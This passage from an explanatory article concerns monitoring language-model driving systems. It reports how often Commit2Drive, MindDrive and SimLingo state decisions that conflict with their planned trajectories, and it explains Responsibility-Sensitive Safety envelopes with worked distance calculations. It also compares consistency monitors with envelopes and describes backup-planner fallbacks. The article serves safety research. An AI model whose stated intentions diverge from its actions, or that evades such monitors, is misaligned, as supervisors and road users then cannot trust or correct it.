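The figure for MindDrive may overstate how often its stated decisions conflict with its plans. In the most common conflict, it stated that it would maintain a certain speed, such as a moderate one, while planning to accelerate. Zhang and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but a slow car may have to accelerate to reach a moderate speed. Comparing only whether the car will yield lowers the mismatch rate to 18.8 percent for MindDrive and 0.8 percent for Commit2Drive.

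A test that forced the decision to a different value gives stronger evidence. Commit2Drive's trajectory followed the forced decision at least 99 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 30 percent for MindDrive. This shows that Commit2Drive's stated decision controls its planned speed, but not that the stated facts about the scene led to the decision.

The last column of the table matters most to someone watching the car. Commit2Drive makes a new plan several times a second, and each plan matches its own decision, but the next decision may be different. A supervisor who reads "slow down" would see the car do something else about half the time. Some changes are correct, for example if a pedestrian steps out after the announcement. But the announcement is a poor forecast of what the car will do. SimLingo's announcements were better forecasts, although they contradicted its own plans more often.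 The researchers leave this problem to future work.

The model takes about 260 milliseconds per plan, only slightly longer than MindDrive's 246. A more serious limitation is that its stated manoeuvres cover only speed, so they could not have included the nudge around the bin. The model also does not drive much better than comparable models. It completed 56 percent of 220 test routes, compared with the 55 percent published for MindDrive, although MindDrive completed only 47 percent when Zhang and colleagues ran it on their own computer.

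Consistency also does not protect the car from perception mistakes. If the detectors miss a pedestrian, the language model may decide to accelerate, and the planner will carry out that decision. On two routes illustrated in the paper, Commit2Drive's decisions and plans agreed about 95 percent of the time, far more often than MindDrive's, but each model collided once on each route.

### Safety envelopes

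A safety envelope is a set of limits, such as a minimum distance from other vehicles, that the car must stay within regardless of what it intends to do. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driving technology company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken". It uses positions and speeds and needs no stated plan.

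For a car following another, RSS assumes the worst reasonable case. The vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, and the car behind keeps accelerating until it has had time to respond, then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than b_max. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

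Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and a is 2, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 7.75 metres before it responds and 32 metres while braking, and the front car covers 14.1 metres while braking. The safe distance is therefore about 25.7 metres. If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car has to brake after its response time until the gap is safe again.

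Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds in this way will never hit the one in front, provided that the other car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. This guarantee is much stronger than what Commit2Drive or the consistency monitors provide, but it depends on the assumed values and on accurate measurements. If b_max were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and keep 39.75 metres away in the example, which would disrupt normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumed values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out that the required responses may be quite harsh, so an envelope can also cause unnecessary discomfort.

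If the car had to wait for DeepSeek to approve a plan before acting on it, the response time would rise from 0.5 to about 4.25 seconds, and the safe distance given by the formula would rise from 26 to 137 metres. With Jev as the monitor, the safe distance would rise only to about 28 metres.

Envelopes and consistency monitors catch different mistakes, as some invented cases show.

| What happens | Consistency monitor | Safety envelope |
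|---|---|---|
| The car announces a lane change but stays in its lane, well clear of traffic | Alarm | No alarm |
| The car announces that it will keep its speed, and does so much too close to the vehicle ahead | No alarm | Alarm |
| The car announces a stop but accelerates towards a stationary vehicle | Alarm | Alarm |
| The sensors miss a pedestrian, and the car announces that the way is clear and drives on | No alarm | No alarm |

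The first case may be harmless, or it may be an early sign of a fault that an envelope would detect only when the car was close to something. In the last case, both checks fail because they rely on the same mistaken picture of the road.

Yu and colleagues included a simple monitor of this kind in their tests. It raised an alarm if any other road user was inside the area the car could reach within two seconds. It caught 4 of the 9 unsafe trajectories that accompanied sound sentences, with 33 false alarms. The lane-aware monitor caught 7 with every judge, with 18 to 38 false alarms. This does not show that consistency monitors are better than envelopes, because the two-second rule is much cruder than RSS and the simulator did not supply the traffic-light states and physical boundaries that more advanced safety monitors need.

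Companies that put language or end-to-end models in cars have kept a separate safety layer. NVIDIA describes DRIVE AV, the software it developed for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, as an end-to-end AI system with a conventional safety system running in parallel. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) explains that the company's vision-language model advises the planner on complicated scenes but does not output trajectories, and that formal safety layers govern safety-critical control. In such a design, a false sentence can still lead to a poor decision, but the safety layer does not depend on the sentence.

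An envelope can also have an intermediate stage between normal driving and braking. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, designed one for a car that gets its trajectories from a remote computer, which adds delay. Suppose the response time is 1 second with the remote planner and 0.6 seconds if the car switches to its own, including the time to switch. With the other numbers from the example, the safe distance is 38.1 metres for the remote planner and 28.1 metres for the car's own. A gap of 33 metres is too short for the remote planner but long enough for the car's own, so the car enters a "guarded" state. It keeps following the remote planner but starts running its own at a reduced rate. It switches to its own planner and brakes only if the gap falls below 28.1 metres.

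A mismatch between the stated manoeuvre and the planned path could trigger the same kind of preparation. The car would start its backup planner at the first alarm and hand over control only if the mismatch persisted or the car left its safety envelope. A false alarm would then use some computing power instead of causing a sudden stop. Nobody has tested this combination, and Yu and colleagues ran their monitors only on recorded outputs, so it is not yet known whether acting on the alarms would make a car safer.
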